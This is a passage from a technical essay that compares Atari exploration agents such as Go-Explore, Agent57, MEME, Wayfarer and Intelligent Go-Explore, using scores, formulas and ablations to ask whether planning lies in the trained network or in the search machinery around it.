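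The 2021 version of Go-Explore also includes some direct imitation. Of the 272 copies of the game used in training, 16 replay the recorded routes instead of playing. Training pushes the network towards a recorded action with a strength proportional to $\max(0, R - V(s))$, where $R$ is the reward that followed in the recording and $V(s)$ is the network's own estimate of future reward in that situation. The network therefore imitates an action only where the recorded reward was higher than its estimate. GowU provides no actions to imitate, because its search program keeps saved game states several decisions apart and discards the button presses between them. PPO therefore has to find every action itself.

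The search frames in the results table are the total for the ten searches behind each network. Each search took 2 billion frames in basic Go-Explore, 1 billion in Go-Explore with game knowledge, and 400 million (Montezuma's Revenge) or 600 million (Pitfall) in GowU.

| Method and game | Search frames | Average result of the search | Training frames | Network's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
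| Go-Explore, Montezuma's Revenge | 20 billion | 24,758 | 10 billion | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, Pitfall | 20 billion | 6,945 | 10 billion | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, Montezuma's Revenge | 10 billion | Reached the end of level 3 | 10 billion | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, Pitfall | 10 billion | Found all 255 rooms | 15 billion | 102,571 |
| GowU, Montezuma's Revenge | 4 billion | 98,249 | 15–20 billion | 196,312 |
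| GowU, Pitfall | 6 billion | 54,440 | 15–20 billion | 101,972 |

According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the maximum score in Pitfall is 112,000 points, and the human record for Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million. The networks reached these scores under harder conditions than the search programs, which ran in the deterministic game.

Go-Explore's final network is fairly small. It takes the last four screens as input and has three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, two fully connected layers and a recurrent layer made of gated recurrent units (GRUs). It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The network plays on its own, without access to the archive, the cells or the saved emulator states. Even in the version with game knowledge, its only input is the screen.

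The GRU layer could hold a plan, but high scores don't seem to depend on having such a layer. The network that Mhammedi and Cohan describe has no recurrent layer. On Pitfall it receives only the last four screens and still averages almost 102,000 points. On Montezuma's Revenge it also receives the screen from the moment of its last reward, which helps it distinguish between visits to the same room. If this network compares possible futures, it has to start again from scratch at every decision.

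The division of labour has a weakness, which Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. There is a safe overpass some distance away, but a search that saves its progress will probably find a lucky way straight through the traffic and keep that route instead because it is shorter. The cars move differently every time, so there may be no policy that can get through the traffic reliably, and training on the route may fail. Ecoffet and colleagues say this wasn't a major obstacle in their experiments. GowU searches with sticky actions on, but it also saves its progress, so a lucky escape could survive there too. In both methods, the search finds a route that has worked once, and only the network's training tests whether it works repeatedly.

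### What the network's training adds

One could object that this gives the search program too much credit. Robustification often uses more frames than exploration and often raises the score, so training the network must do more than copy what the search found.

In GowU, training takes roughly three to five times as many frames as the ten searches together, and Mhammedi and Cohan say that exploration has become "effectively the easier part". In basic Go-Explore, training takes more frames than search only if one counts a single search, since each network draws on 20 billion frames of search and trains for 10 billion. In any case, frames are a poor measure of planning, because a plan can take much longer to practise than to make. The network has to learn to time its jumps from the screen while a quarter of its commands are ignored, and that takes a lot of practice even when the search has already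 found the route.

A network that outscores the search is better evidence, but this doesn't always happen. In the 11 games on which Ecoffet and colleagues trained networks without game knowledge, the network beat the average search result in seven, tied in one and did worse in three. On Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 for the search to 7,588 for the network. The researchers say the gains occur because training is better than the search at picking up small improvements in score, and because the network can follow the best of its ten routes while still learning from the others.

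By a rough estimate, GowU's networks did considerably better than even the best route they are likely to have trained on, so the choice among ten routes can explain only part of their advantage over the search. The search scores on Montezuma's Revenge have a standard deviation of about 18,100. If they are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, at around 126,000. The networks averaged 196,312. On Pitfall, the same calculation gives about 77,000, compared with 101,972 for the networks. However, the search was still improving when it stopped. Its average on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 89,485 to 98,249 over the last 100 million frames, so part of the gap reflects how long each phase ran.

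Some of the extra points come from behaviour that looks deliberate. Mhammedi and Cohan report that some of their best networks move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the first key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for keys. Trial and error could have produced this habit without foresight, as with the key that reappeared for Salimans and Chen's agent. Some levels require the first room's key more than once, so the recorded routes may already have included the wait.

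The networks trained with game knowledge go much further beyond their recorded routes. The search had reached the end of level 3, but when Ecoffet and colleagues removed the usual time limit, one network often scored more than 40 million points in about 58 hours of continuous play. However, the game has only three different levels, so the later ones presumably repeat the third, and responses learned there would work again in each repeat.

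Outside Atari, GowU also trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, with the positions of both changing between episodes. Each search solved one fixed arrangement, in about 275,000 frames on average. Training then took a median of 222 million frames, and the resulting networks succeeded in 95% of episodes with varying arrangements. A single stored sequence of movements couldn't do that, so the network must have learned something more general, perhaps to move the hand to the ball and then to the target, wherever they are. A rule like that works for new positions without comparing possible futures, though the success rate doesn't rule out a network that does compare them.

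So "copying" is the wrong word for what the network's training contributes. But the objection mostly shifts credit from the search program to PPO, and PPO's trial and error also ends before the finished agent plays.

Training on the output of a search could in principle teach a network to search. Carlson fine-tuned a navigation model on recordings of an explorer that walked through simulated homes until it saw the object it was looking for. In unfamiliar homes, the model then reached its goal in 18% of episodes, compared with 11% for a model trained on shortest paths. A shortest path leads straight to an object the model can't yet see, so it contains no example of looking for anything. The advantage didn't clearly extend to new kinds of object, and looking around a home is a different skill from comparing routes internally. Still, the result suggests that a network can learn to search if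 the recordings contain searching. Go-Explore's recordings contain very little of it, because the program takes the shortest of the highest-scoring routes from each Atari search and leaves out nearly all the failed attempts that led to it.

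## Planning learned by the network: the case from Agent57

Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, starts every episode at the beginning of the game. It has no archive of routes and no demonstration, and no program returns it to a distant room by restoring a saved game, as one does in Go-Explore. The network has to reach each distant room by its own actions, so whatever guides those actions must come from its weights or from what has happened since the episode began. Agent57 is therefore the best case for the view that a network can learn directed exploration through training.

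*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier DeepMind agent called Never Give Up. Both agents use a recurrent network that estimates the future reward after each action, much as DQN does. Neither has a component that predicts the next screen.

### A novelty reward that starts afresh

Most novelty rewards shrink permanently as an agent becomes familiar with a place, and Ecoffet and colleagues blamed this for detachment. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues) addressed the problem with a two-part reward, one part of which resets every episode.

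The first part measures novelty within the episode. An embedding network turns each screen into a short list of numbers. It learns to do this by guessing, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Details that the agent can't influence don't help with the guess, so the embedding tends to leave them out. A program stores the embedding of every screen in an episodic memory, which it empties when the episode ends. The reward for a screen $x$ is

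$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(f(x))}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(f(x), f_i)} + c}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, $n$ is the number of times the agent has been in a similar place during this episode, and $c$ is a small constant. Since screens rarely repeat exactly, the program estimates $n$ by adding up the similarity $K$ between the new embedding and each of the ten closest ones in memory. $K$ is 1 for an exact match and close to 0 for most other screens. With the constants in *Never Give Up*, the agent gets a reward of about 0.32 for a screen identical to ten stored ones and nearly 10 for a screen at a typical distance from its neighbours.

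Go-Explore uses almost the same inverse square root when choosing which cell to start the next burst of exploration from. In Agent57, it only determines how much reward the agent receives after it arrives somewhere.

The second part measures novelty over the whole of training. It uses the same prediction error as GowU, a method known as random network distillation. A multiplier $\alpha$ equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the prediction error exceeds its average. The full reward is

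$$r^i = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The multiplier triples the episodic reward for a screen whose error is two standard deviations above average and leaves it unchanged for a familiar screen. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the agent is rewarded again in the next episode even for a corridor it has walked a thousand times. In Ecoffet and colleagues' example of the two mazes, the agent would again earn some reward for walking back to the half-explored maze.

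Agent57 also has some protection against derailment, in which random actions spoil the trip back to a promising place. It collects experience with 256 copies of the game, each with its own rate of random actions, from 40% down to about 0.03%. At the lowest rate, a copy completes a 70-decision trip without a random action about 98% of the time. The copies with low rates still explore, because the network has learned to prefer actions that lead to new places.

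### Thirty-two policies in one network

An agent that chases novelty all the time may neglect the score. Never Give Up and Agent57 therefore train a family of 32 policies, each with its own mixture of the game's reward $r^e$ and the novelty reward:

$$r_j = r^e + \beta_j r^i$$

The novelty weight $\beta_j$ ranges from 0, for a policy trained only on the game score, to 0.3. The values follow an S-shaped curve, so 12 policies have weights below 0.03 and 13 have weights above 0.27. Each policy also has its own discount factor $\gamma_j$. In Agent57, the discount factor is 0.9999 for the score-only policy, so a reward 10,000 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. For the most exploratory policy it is 0.99, and a reward counts for about 37% of its value when it is only 100 steps away. Exploratory policies can use a shorter horizon because they receive some novelty reward at almost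 every step.

Never Give Up uses one network for all the policies and tells it which policy to follow. Agent57 splits the estimate between two networks of the same design, one for each kind of reward:

$$Q(x,a,j) = Q_e(x,a,j) + \beta_j\, Q_i(x,a,j)$$

Suppose that jumping has $Q_e = 2$ and $Q_i = 10$, while waiting has $Q_e = 3$ and $Q_i = 4$. If every policy had these estimates, the policy with $\beta = 0$ would wait, since 3 is more than 2. The policy with $\beta = 0.3$ would jump, since $2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5$ is more than $3 + 0.3 \times 4 = 4.2$.

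Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues tested splitting the network in two, using a small room with one coin, where picking up the coin ends the episode. A score-seeking policy should go straight to the coin, while a novelty-seeking policy should avoid it and visit all the other squares. With a single network, the score-seeking policy got worse as the novelty weight increased. With two networks, the agent was much less sensitive to the weight.

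The policies seem to benefit from each other's learning mainly through the network's shared weights. In Never Give Up's standard version, each policy trains only on episodes it played itself. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mixed in episodes from the other policies, average performance on hard-exploration games fell slightly. They concluded that shared weights matter more than shared data. On Pitfall, the score-seeking policy benefited from what the exploratory ones had learned, but on Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the score-seeking one. Scores above about 16,000 require reaching the second level, which takes many steps that bring no immediate reward and some that the agent can't undo.

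### One choice per episode

If some planning still happens outside Agent57's network, it might be in the meta-controller, the only part that chooses among policies. The meta-controller is a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. At the start of an episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies, and the network follows it until the episode ends. The bandit then receives the episode's score. Each copy of the game has its own bandit, and a separate one picks the policy when the agent is tested.

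Half the time, the bandit picks an arm at random. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(a)}}$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times it has picked arm $a$ in the last 160 episodes and $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the average score in those episodes. (A table of settings in the *Agent57* paper gives 90 episodes instead of 160.) The second term is a bonus for arms that the bandit has rarely tried. The window makes it forget old scores, which it has to do because the policies keep changing.

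Take a case with only three arms, in a game where a single episode has earned 100 points and all the others have earned nothing:

| Policy | Episodes in the window | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $\beta = 0.15$ | 44 | 2.27 | 0.15 | 2.42 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The middle policy has the highest total. The bandit picks it with probability 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%, because a random pick may also select it. Without the 100 points, the third policy would have had the highest total because it had been tried least. The bonus can't exceed 1, so if scores enter the formula as raw game points, even one small success outweighs the bonus.

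The bandit chooses one of 32 options per episode, which carries at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of information. Finding the first key in Montezuma's Revenge by chance is about as hard as guessing 19 two-way choices correctly in a row, and specifying those choices would take 19 bits. The bandit's choice therefore can't specify the way to the first key, let alone a route through a dozen rooms. The bandit also chooses before the first move, so it can't react to anything that happens during the episode.

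Five bits would be enough to pick one of 32 routes already stored in the network. The bandit also makes many choices during training that affect which experience the network learns from. The argument therefore shows only that the route can't be in the bandit during play, so the network must supply it, either by retrieving a stored route or by computing one.

### Scores with and without the meta-controller

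Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed that mark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It took longer on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and longest on Skiing, which required 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's speed. Each test began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, but didn't use sticky actions.

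The table gives average scores from the *Agent57* paper. R2D2 is the recurrent agent that Never Give Up builds on, and the version of R2D2 in the table uses the same training loss as Agent57. MuZero, also from DeepMind, learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible futures before each move.

| Agent | Novelty reward | Meta-controller | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
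| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| MuZero | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| R2D2 | No | No | 2,300 | −0.45 |
| R2D2 with meta-controller | No | Yes | 3,000 | 0 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No | 19,094 | 15,334 |
| Never Give Up with split networks | Yes | No | 11,540 | 15,195 |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | 9,352 | 18,756 |

Every agent with the novelty reward did well on Pitfall, and none of the others scored above zero. The meta-controller made little difference there, and both versions of Never Give Up, which has no meta-controller, beat Agent57 on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent can therefore succeed at both games without one. These results don't show that the meta-controller does harm, because scores vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12,600 for Never Give Up on Montezuma's Revenge.

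The meta-controller helps more in other games, such as Skiing, where the player learns the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. The agent therefore needs a discount close to 1, which makes training unstable in many other games. The meta-controller lets Agent57 favour such a discount only in games where it helps. Never Give Up with split networks averaged −19,818 on Skiing. A version of Agent57 that differed mainly in having the meta-controller and the higher discounts averaged −4,279, just above the human score of −4,337.

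MuZero plans while it plays but still scored zero, as UCT did, probably because a search provides little guidance when none of the futures it can reach contains a reward. Never Give Up also receives a reward for novelty, so it can learn before it earns any reward from the game. In Pitfall, its network crossed 14 rooms before reaching the game's first reward and visited 46 rooms in an average episode.

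### The same design with far fewer frames

Agent57's successor, MEME, keeps the novelty reward and the family of policies but reduces the family to 16, so the bandit's choice among them carries only 4 bits. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues report in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) that MEME beat the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. After a billion frames, it averaged 12,437 on Montezuma's Revenge and 46,735 on Pitfall, compared with 200 and 274 for Agent57 at that point.

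Much of the gain came from making a rare reward affect the estimates for earlier steps sooner. Like DQN, Agent57 trains its estimates towards targets computed partly with an older copy of the network, which delays this effect. MEME uses the current network instead. To keep training stable, it ignores any update that would move an estimate further from the older copy's when the two already differ too much. Removing this change hurt performance more than removing any other. MEME also trains every policy on every episode, whichever policy played it. None of these changes makes the agent look ahead during play.

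MEME does not even compare action values when it acts. Its network has an extra output, a policy head, which learns to imitate the choices that the value estimates would lead to. During play, the agent takes the action to which the policy head assigns the highest probability, so it needs the value estimates only for training.

Kapturowski and colleagues also trained and tested MEME with sticky actions. It still beat the human average on every game within 505 million frames, so the design doesn't depend on memorised button sequences. Its average score fell to 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and to 7,821 on Pitfall. The standard deviation on Pitfall was 16,816 over five runs, roughly what would result if one run scored about 39,000 and the other four scored almost nothing. The researchers suspect that sticky actions disturb the embedding network, which is trained to predict the agent's actions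 and so learns from wrong answers whenever the game ignores a command.

### Whether the weights hold a route

Even if Agent57's directions are in its weights, the network may not be planning. Training could have stored a learned route in the value estimates. Each update moves the estimate for an action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. When the agent first finds a treasure, the estimate for the last step goes up, then the one for the step before, and so on back along the path. Eventually, the best-rated action on each screen leads towards the treasure, so the agent can reach it without representing any step beyond the next, as with the table that learned the cliff walk.

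The novelty reward makes a route easier to learn. Like the checkpoints that Aytar and colleagues placed along a video, it provides reward at short intervals, so the network can learn each stretch separately. Agent57 also learned from decades' worth of play, in games with the same map every time. Its scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are as consistent with a stored route as with planning.

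*Never Give Up* describes a simpler experiment whose results a stored route can't explain, because the maze had a new random layout in each episode. The researchers put a single exploratory policy into this maze of 21 by 21 squares and rewarded it only for novelty. Touching a wall ended the episode. The wall pieces changed colour at random at every step, so an agent rewarded for any unfamiliar image could collect reward without moving. Agents with an untrained embedding, or with random network distillation alone, learned to avoid the walls but not to explore.

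The full version learned to explore any maze of this kind. It followed each branch as far as it could and then turned back, often for a few dozen steps, to reach a part it hadn't visited. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compare this to depth-first search, a standard search algorithm. The agent couldn't have stored routes through mazes it had never seen, so the weights must contain a general method for exploring them. This is the strongest evidence from either agent that a network can learn to direct its own search, which a separate program does in Go-Explore.

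Even so, this search takes place in the maze and not necessarily inside the network. The agent finds out where a corridor leads by walking down it. A fairly simple rule would produce the same behaviour: take an unvisited branch if there is one, and otherwise go back. To follow this rule, the network must remember where it has been, but it doesn't have to compare possible futures. It might still compare them, since it can see the whole maze from above and could work out which branch is longest before entering it, but the agent's movements alone don't show whether it does.

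### The novelty signal during play

Another objection is that code outside the policy determines what counts as new. This code looks up the nearest embeddings in the episodic memory, and people chose the formula that turns their distances into a reward. If the code ran only in training, it would be part of the base optimizer's objective, like the game score, and the finished network would play without it.

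But Agent57 also computes the novelty reward when it plays. According to the appendix of *Agent57*, the network receives the novelty reward from the previous step as an input, along with the screen, the previous action, the previous game reward, its recurrent state and the number of the current policy. The evaluator, which measures the agent's score, acts in the same way. Never Give Up's evaluator also computes the novelty reward and feeds it to the network. Even the policy with $\beta = 0$, which gains nothing from novelty, receives this reward as an input.

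The network receives this input because the reward for a place depends on where else the agent has been in the episode. A network that saw only the screen would have to learn from rewards it couldn't predict. During play, the same number could also help the network explore. A low value means the agent has been in this place before, which in the maze would be a cue to look for another branch.

The memory behind this number has room for 30,000 embeddings, and an episode of the maximum length, 30 minutes, has only 27,000 decisions. A record of everywhere the agent has been therefore exists outside the network for the whole episode, somewhat like Go-Explore's archive. However, the network can't look anything up in it. It receives one number per step, which describes the place it has just reached but not where unexplored rooms are or how to get to them, so the network still has to work out the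 direction itself.

MEME's network receives more, including the two parts of the novelty reward as separate inputs and the previous embedding. The claim that the network explores by itself therefore needs a qualification for both agents, since a program outside the network computes how new its surroundings are and supplies the result as input. One could measure how much this matters by replacing that input with a constant in a trained agent and counting the rooms it still reaches.

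### Skills that the network chooses itself

Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado presented in October 2026, needs no novelty signal while it plays. It learns skills, known as options, and a main network chooses among ten skills and the 18 joystick actions based on estimated game reward. A chosen skill controls the joystick until it ends. It has a 20% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average.

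A separate network supplies the rewards for training the skills. It learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent moves around and that the agent can influence. For each of five features, Wayfarer trains one skill to increase it and one to decrease it. A feature that changes mainly when Joe passes from one part of the pyramid to another would produce one skill for going there and one for coming back. The network is needed only for training these skills, so the agent can play without it.

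Wayfarer learns from a single copy of the game, with sticky actions. After 200 million frames, its median score on Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, slightly above the human average. Two standard agents of the same type, Rainbow and IQN, scored 0. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on imagined experience, scored 2,524.

To see when the agent relies on its skills, Lintunen and Machado took saved copies of the network from one training run on Montezuma's Revenge. They showed each copy the screens in its stored experience, room by room, and counted how often it chose a skill over a joystick action. A random choice among the 28 skills and actions would pick a skill 36% of the time. Soon after the agent discovered a room, the network chose skills much more often than chance. As the room became familiar, it shifted to joystick actions.

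The main network makes these choices at every step where no skill is active, whereas Agent57's bandit chooses once per episode. In this run, the network's value estimates were higher for longer, directed movements in rooms where the agent had little experience. This is a form of directed exploration encoded in the weights, though the network may simply have learned that skills had recently led to rewards in those rooms.

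The way Wayfarer stores its experience helps to explain the shift. When the agent starts a skill, the program records the skill as the action for that step, then records the joystick actions for the remaining steps. Each use of a skill therefore also trains the main network to choose the joystick actions along the same path, and in time the network can follow that path without the skill.

Lintunen and Machado describe this process as distilling the skills' experience into a policy "via planning". They treat the stored experience as a model of the game and repeated training on it as planning with that model. On their reading, Wayfarer plans by updating its weights. When the main network acts, it takes whichever action or skill has the highest estimated value.

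Wayfarer failed to score on Pitfall, but one of its skills runs to the right across the holes and climbs back up whenever it falls underground, where Garmulewicz and colleagues' agent got stuck. The skill climbs out by taking the action with the highest learned value at each step, so even a recovery that looks like replanning doesn't require the agent to compare routes.

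## Planning as a property of the network and its machinery together

Agent57's network receives a novelty signal from outside while it plays, but no directions. In some other systems, a program gives directions during play and a network carries them out, and neither makes much progress without the other. For these systems, it may be a mistake to ask whether the planning is in the network or outside it, because the question assumes that one part does the planning. The best example is what Ecoffet and colleagues call policy-based Go-Explore.

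### A network that follows directions

Unlike basic Go-Explore, policy-based Go-Explore never restores a saved emulator state. Every episode starts at the beginning of the game, with sticky actions on, and a network has to move Joe to the chosen cell. The network is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that its input includes a goal, here the chosen cell, as well as the screen. The cell is described by the same features as in the version of Go-Explore with game knowledge, such as Joe's room and position.

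In early experiments, the researchers told the network only its final destination, and it performed poorly. They suspect that such networks struggle when the goal is far away. The program therefore gives directions one cell at a time:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring cells where the agent has spent few steps, and looks up the best known route there as a sequence of cells. It merges consecutive repeats, so a long wait in one cell counts once.
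2. It gives the network the first cell as its goal. When Joe reaches that cell or any of the nine after it, the network earns a reward of 1, and the goal becomes the cell after the one he reached.
3. When Joe reaches the last cell, the network earns a reward of 3 and exploration begins.

The window of ten cells allows shortcuts. If the goal is the 12th cell and Joe lands in the 17th, the program makes the 18th his next goal instead of sending him back. PPO trains the network on these rewards plus the game's own.

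The directions leave many details to the network, such as how to time a jump. Losing a life carried no penalty, so in Montezuma's Revenge the network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. It then often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the emulator library stops a player on the last life from going on to the next level. The researchers therefore ended each episode at the first death.

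Once Joe has arrived, the program chooses with equal probability between two ways of exploring. It either takes random actions, as in basic Go-Explore, or gives the network new goals, this time without any cells in between. Each new goal is a neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive (10% of the time), any neighbouring cell (22.5%) or a cell from anywhere in the archive (67.5%). The program sets another goal when Joe reaches the current one or after 100 steps.

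Chance decides between the two methods, so both start from similar places and the comparison is fair. In both games, the network with new goals found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. The methods did equally well at the start of training, and the difference grew as the network learned to move around. The agent also found about twice as many new cells on the way to its destinations as by random actions after arriving. By these ratios, random actions account for about one new cell in seven.

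Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Go-Explore with game knowledge and robustification scored far higher on both, but it relied on saved emulator states.

### Why the search needs both parts

In basic Go-Explore, the archive is complete before anyone trains a network, so the network can't affect what the archive contains. In the policy-based version, the archive and the network depend on each other. A place enters the archive only if the network can reach it or get close enough for random actions to reach it, and the network receives trajectory rewards only for following routes from the archive. As the network improves, the archive grows and provides longer routes for training.

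Ecoffet and colleagues argue, though they did not test it, that this would help in their example of the robot and the busy highway. The policy-based version has to repeat a lucky dash from the start, in different traffic each time, because it cannot save its progress partway across. It is therefore more likely to end up with the route over the bridge, so the network's reliability influences which route the archive keeps.

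The program even adjusts how the network chooses its actions. If Joe hasn't reached the goal after some number of steps $T$, the program divides the network's raw action scores by

$$e = 1 + (0.01\,(t - T))^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps since he last reached a goal. On the way to a destination, $T$ is the number of actions that the stored route took over the same stretch. Suppose the network strongly prefers one of two actions, with raw scores 4 apart, which gives that action a probability of about 98%. After 100 steps too many, $e$ is 2 and the probability drops to 88%. After 200 it is 69%. The network is then acting more randomly because of a counter that it doesn't control.

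When the agent enters a new room, the discovery depends on both the program and the network. The program chooses the destination and the goals after it, and the network produces the movements, using skills it learned on earlier routes from the archive.

### The archive at test time

The network still depends on the archive after training. For the reported scores, the researchers loaded saved copies of the network and tested each by sending it to the highest-scoring cell in the archive 100 times. The network gets to distant cells by following directions stored in the archive, so the score of 97,728 points doesn't show how it would perform with the screen alone.

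The archive can specify the whole route through the pyramid, which is much more information than Agent57's bandit can provide. The bandit's choice of policy carries at most 5 bits per episode. If each new cell on a route is one of four neighbours, naming it takes 2 bits, so a route of 100 cells can carry up to 200 bits.

During the test, however, the program only looks up a finished route. It doesn't compare that route with others or change it if something goes wrong. Judging by the design, one could copy the best list of cells into a file, delete the rest of the archive and get the same score. The claim that the program and the network plan together is therefore weaker for the test, where they only carry out the result, than for training, where they search together.

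*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DTSIL, a similar method that illustrates the same point with a different input. DTSIL also stores routes to many places and trains a network to follow them without restoring saved states. Instead of a single goal, the network receives a sequence of stored locations and a record of where the agent has been in the current episode. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each item in a sequence, picks out the locations that matter for the next move. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that most routes were too long to give the network whole, so it received them in segments.

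In a small grid world, Guo and colleagues found that the network gave most weight to stored locations several steps ahead of the agent. Someone looking inside the network would therefore find signs of places the agent had not yet reached, but these signs would come from the stored route, not from any prediction by the network.

DTSIL averaged 22,616 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 on Pitfall after 3.2 billion frames. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, these scores too come only from following the best stored routes. They report that policy-based Go-Explore led by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall after the same number of frames, and suggest that exploring with the network instead of random actions may explain much of the lead. Guo and colleagues say they tested DTSIL with sticky actions, but Ecoffet and colleagues dispute this.

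### What each system needs in order to play

| System | Where the route is during play | What has to run besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-algorithm agent | In the weights | Nothing |
| Robustified Go-Explore | In the weights | Nothing |
| GowU's distilled policy | In the weights | On Montezuma's Revenge, code that keeps the screen from the last reward |
| Agent57 | In the weights, or computed by the network | The episodic memory and novelty calculation, and a bandit that picks the policy |
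| Policy-based Go-Explore | In the archive, as a list of cells | Code that works out which cell Joe is in and sets the next goal |
| DTSIL | In a store of past routes | Code that reads the agent's location from the console's memory |

The entries for Agent57 slightly overstate what it needs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe an evaluator that alternates between five episodes of training its bandit and five episodes of playing the policy with the best average so far. They report results only from the latter. After training, a fixed policy number could presumably replace the bandit. A single fixed value could not replace the list of cells in policy-based Go-Explore, because the network needs a different goal at each stage of the game.

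### Language models inside a search program

In these Atari systems, people can at least separate training from play. That distinction is less useful when an already trained language model works inside a search program. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced Go-Explore's hand-written rules and random actions with GPT-4 and applied the result to puzzles and text games. The model's weights do not change during the search.

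The model decides which state in the archive to return to, which action to try next, and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. The program stores and restores the states, records which actions the model has already tried from each one, and limits how many states and actions the model may try. The researchers also contribute some of the strategy by prompting the model to explore in the style of Go-Explore.

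In the game Coin Collector, the player looks for a coin in a maze of rooms and sees a description of only the current room. GPT-4 failed completely without an archive, even when it wrote out its reasoning before each move. With the archive, it kept returning to rooms with unexplored exits and removing rooms that had none left, and it almost always found the shortest path. Lu and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores nearby places before distant ones, which nobody had programmed into the system. This result is better evidence for joint planning than anything in the Atari results, because the system chooses among alternatives at the time of use, and GPT-4 and the archive both contribute to the choice.

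Still, the output is a sequence of actions, and in a deterministic game anyone could replay it without the model or the archive. Lu and colleagues suggest using such solutions for further training, much as robustification uses Go-Explore's routes.

How much the program contributes also depends on the model. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Llama-3 400B solved 68% of the problems with the best method that had no archive and 98% with Intelligent Go-Explore. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 80% and 86%. These models are now old, and a stronger one might keep track of unexplored rooms in its own text, without a program.

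Mhammedi and Cohan point to another group of methods, in which a program runs many copies of a language model at once. Each copy writes part of an answer. The program then scores the partial answers, discards weak ones and duplicates strong ones, and the copies continue from there. This is close to GowU's search, except that the saved and restored states are just text. The scores typically come from a process reward model, a second network trained to rate unfinished answers. Saying that the search is "in the network" would be unclear here, because one network generates the options and the other rates them.

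### Drawing the boundary by removal

An obvious reply is that experiments can settle where the boundary is. Take away one part at a time, and see what fails.

This works well for the first three systems in the table of play-time needs, which play without any of the search machinery. It is also informative for systems that follow stored routes. Guo and colleagues tested a version of DTSIL without the trained policy, which repeated the stored button presses and then explored at random. It performed poorly on Atari because it couldn't avoid moving obstacles when the game varied. Ecoffet and colleagues' early experiments come close to the opposite test. Their network did badly when it had a destination but no route, although the training also changed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of removing the route. Both parts are necessary, as the stored route determines where to go and the network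 determines how to get there. So policy-based Go-Explore does have a boundary, even though its search during training crosses it.

Removing components is much less helpful for dividing the credit between the network and its machinery in Intelligent Go-Explore. Lu and colleagues replaced the model's choices of state and action with random ones, let the archive keep everything, or deleted the list of actions already tried. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on the Game of 24, a grid-world task called Put Next To, and a text game about cooking.

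| Part removed | Normally supplied by | Game of 24 | Put Next To | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Choice of action | Model | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Choice of state to return to | Model | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Choice of what to archive | Model | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three choices | Model | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| List of actions already tried | Program | 33 | 72 | 72 |

Which part of the system matters most depends on the task. In the Cooking Game, success falls to zero without the model's choice of action, while the list of tried actions matters much less. In the Game of 24, deleting the list hurts performance more than replacing all three of the model's choices. This is probably because the model repeats itself when it has no record of what it has tried, whereas random choices vary even without one. The result therefore probably doesn't show that the list contributes more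 to planning than GPT-4 does.

In Put Next To, removing the model's three choices one at a time lowers the success rate by 60, 36 and 20 percentage points. These losses overlap, since they total 116 points and the complete system succeeds in only 84% of runs. Such overlap is normal when parts depend on each other. For example, a good choice of state helps little if the next action is random. The exact numbers are uncertain because the results for this task and the Cooking Game come from 25 runs each.

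A more basic problem is that a part can be necessary without doing any planning. Every Atari agent compared here would fail without the screen, but the screen doesn't plan. Locating the planning requires identifying which parts generate alternatives and which parts compare them. In Intelligent Go-Explore, the archive keeps alternatives available and the model evaluates which look promising, so the comparison needs both. In policy-based Go-Explore at test time, neither the program nor the stored route compares anything, so any comparison would have to happen inside the network as it computes how to reach the next cell.

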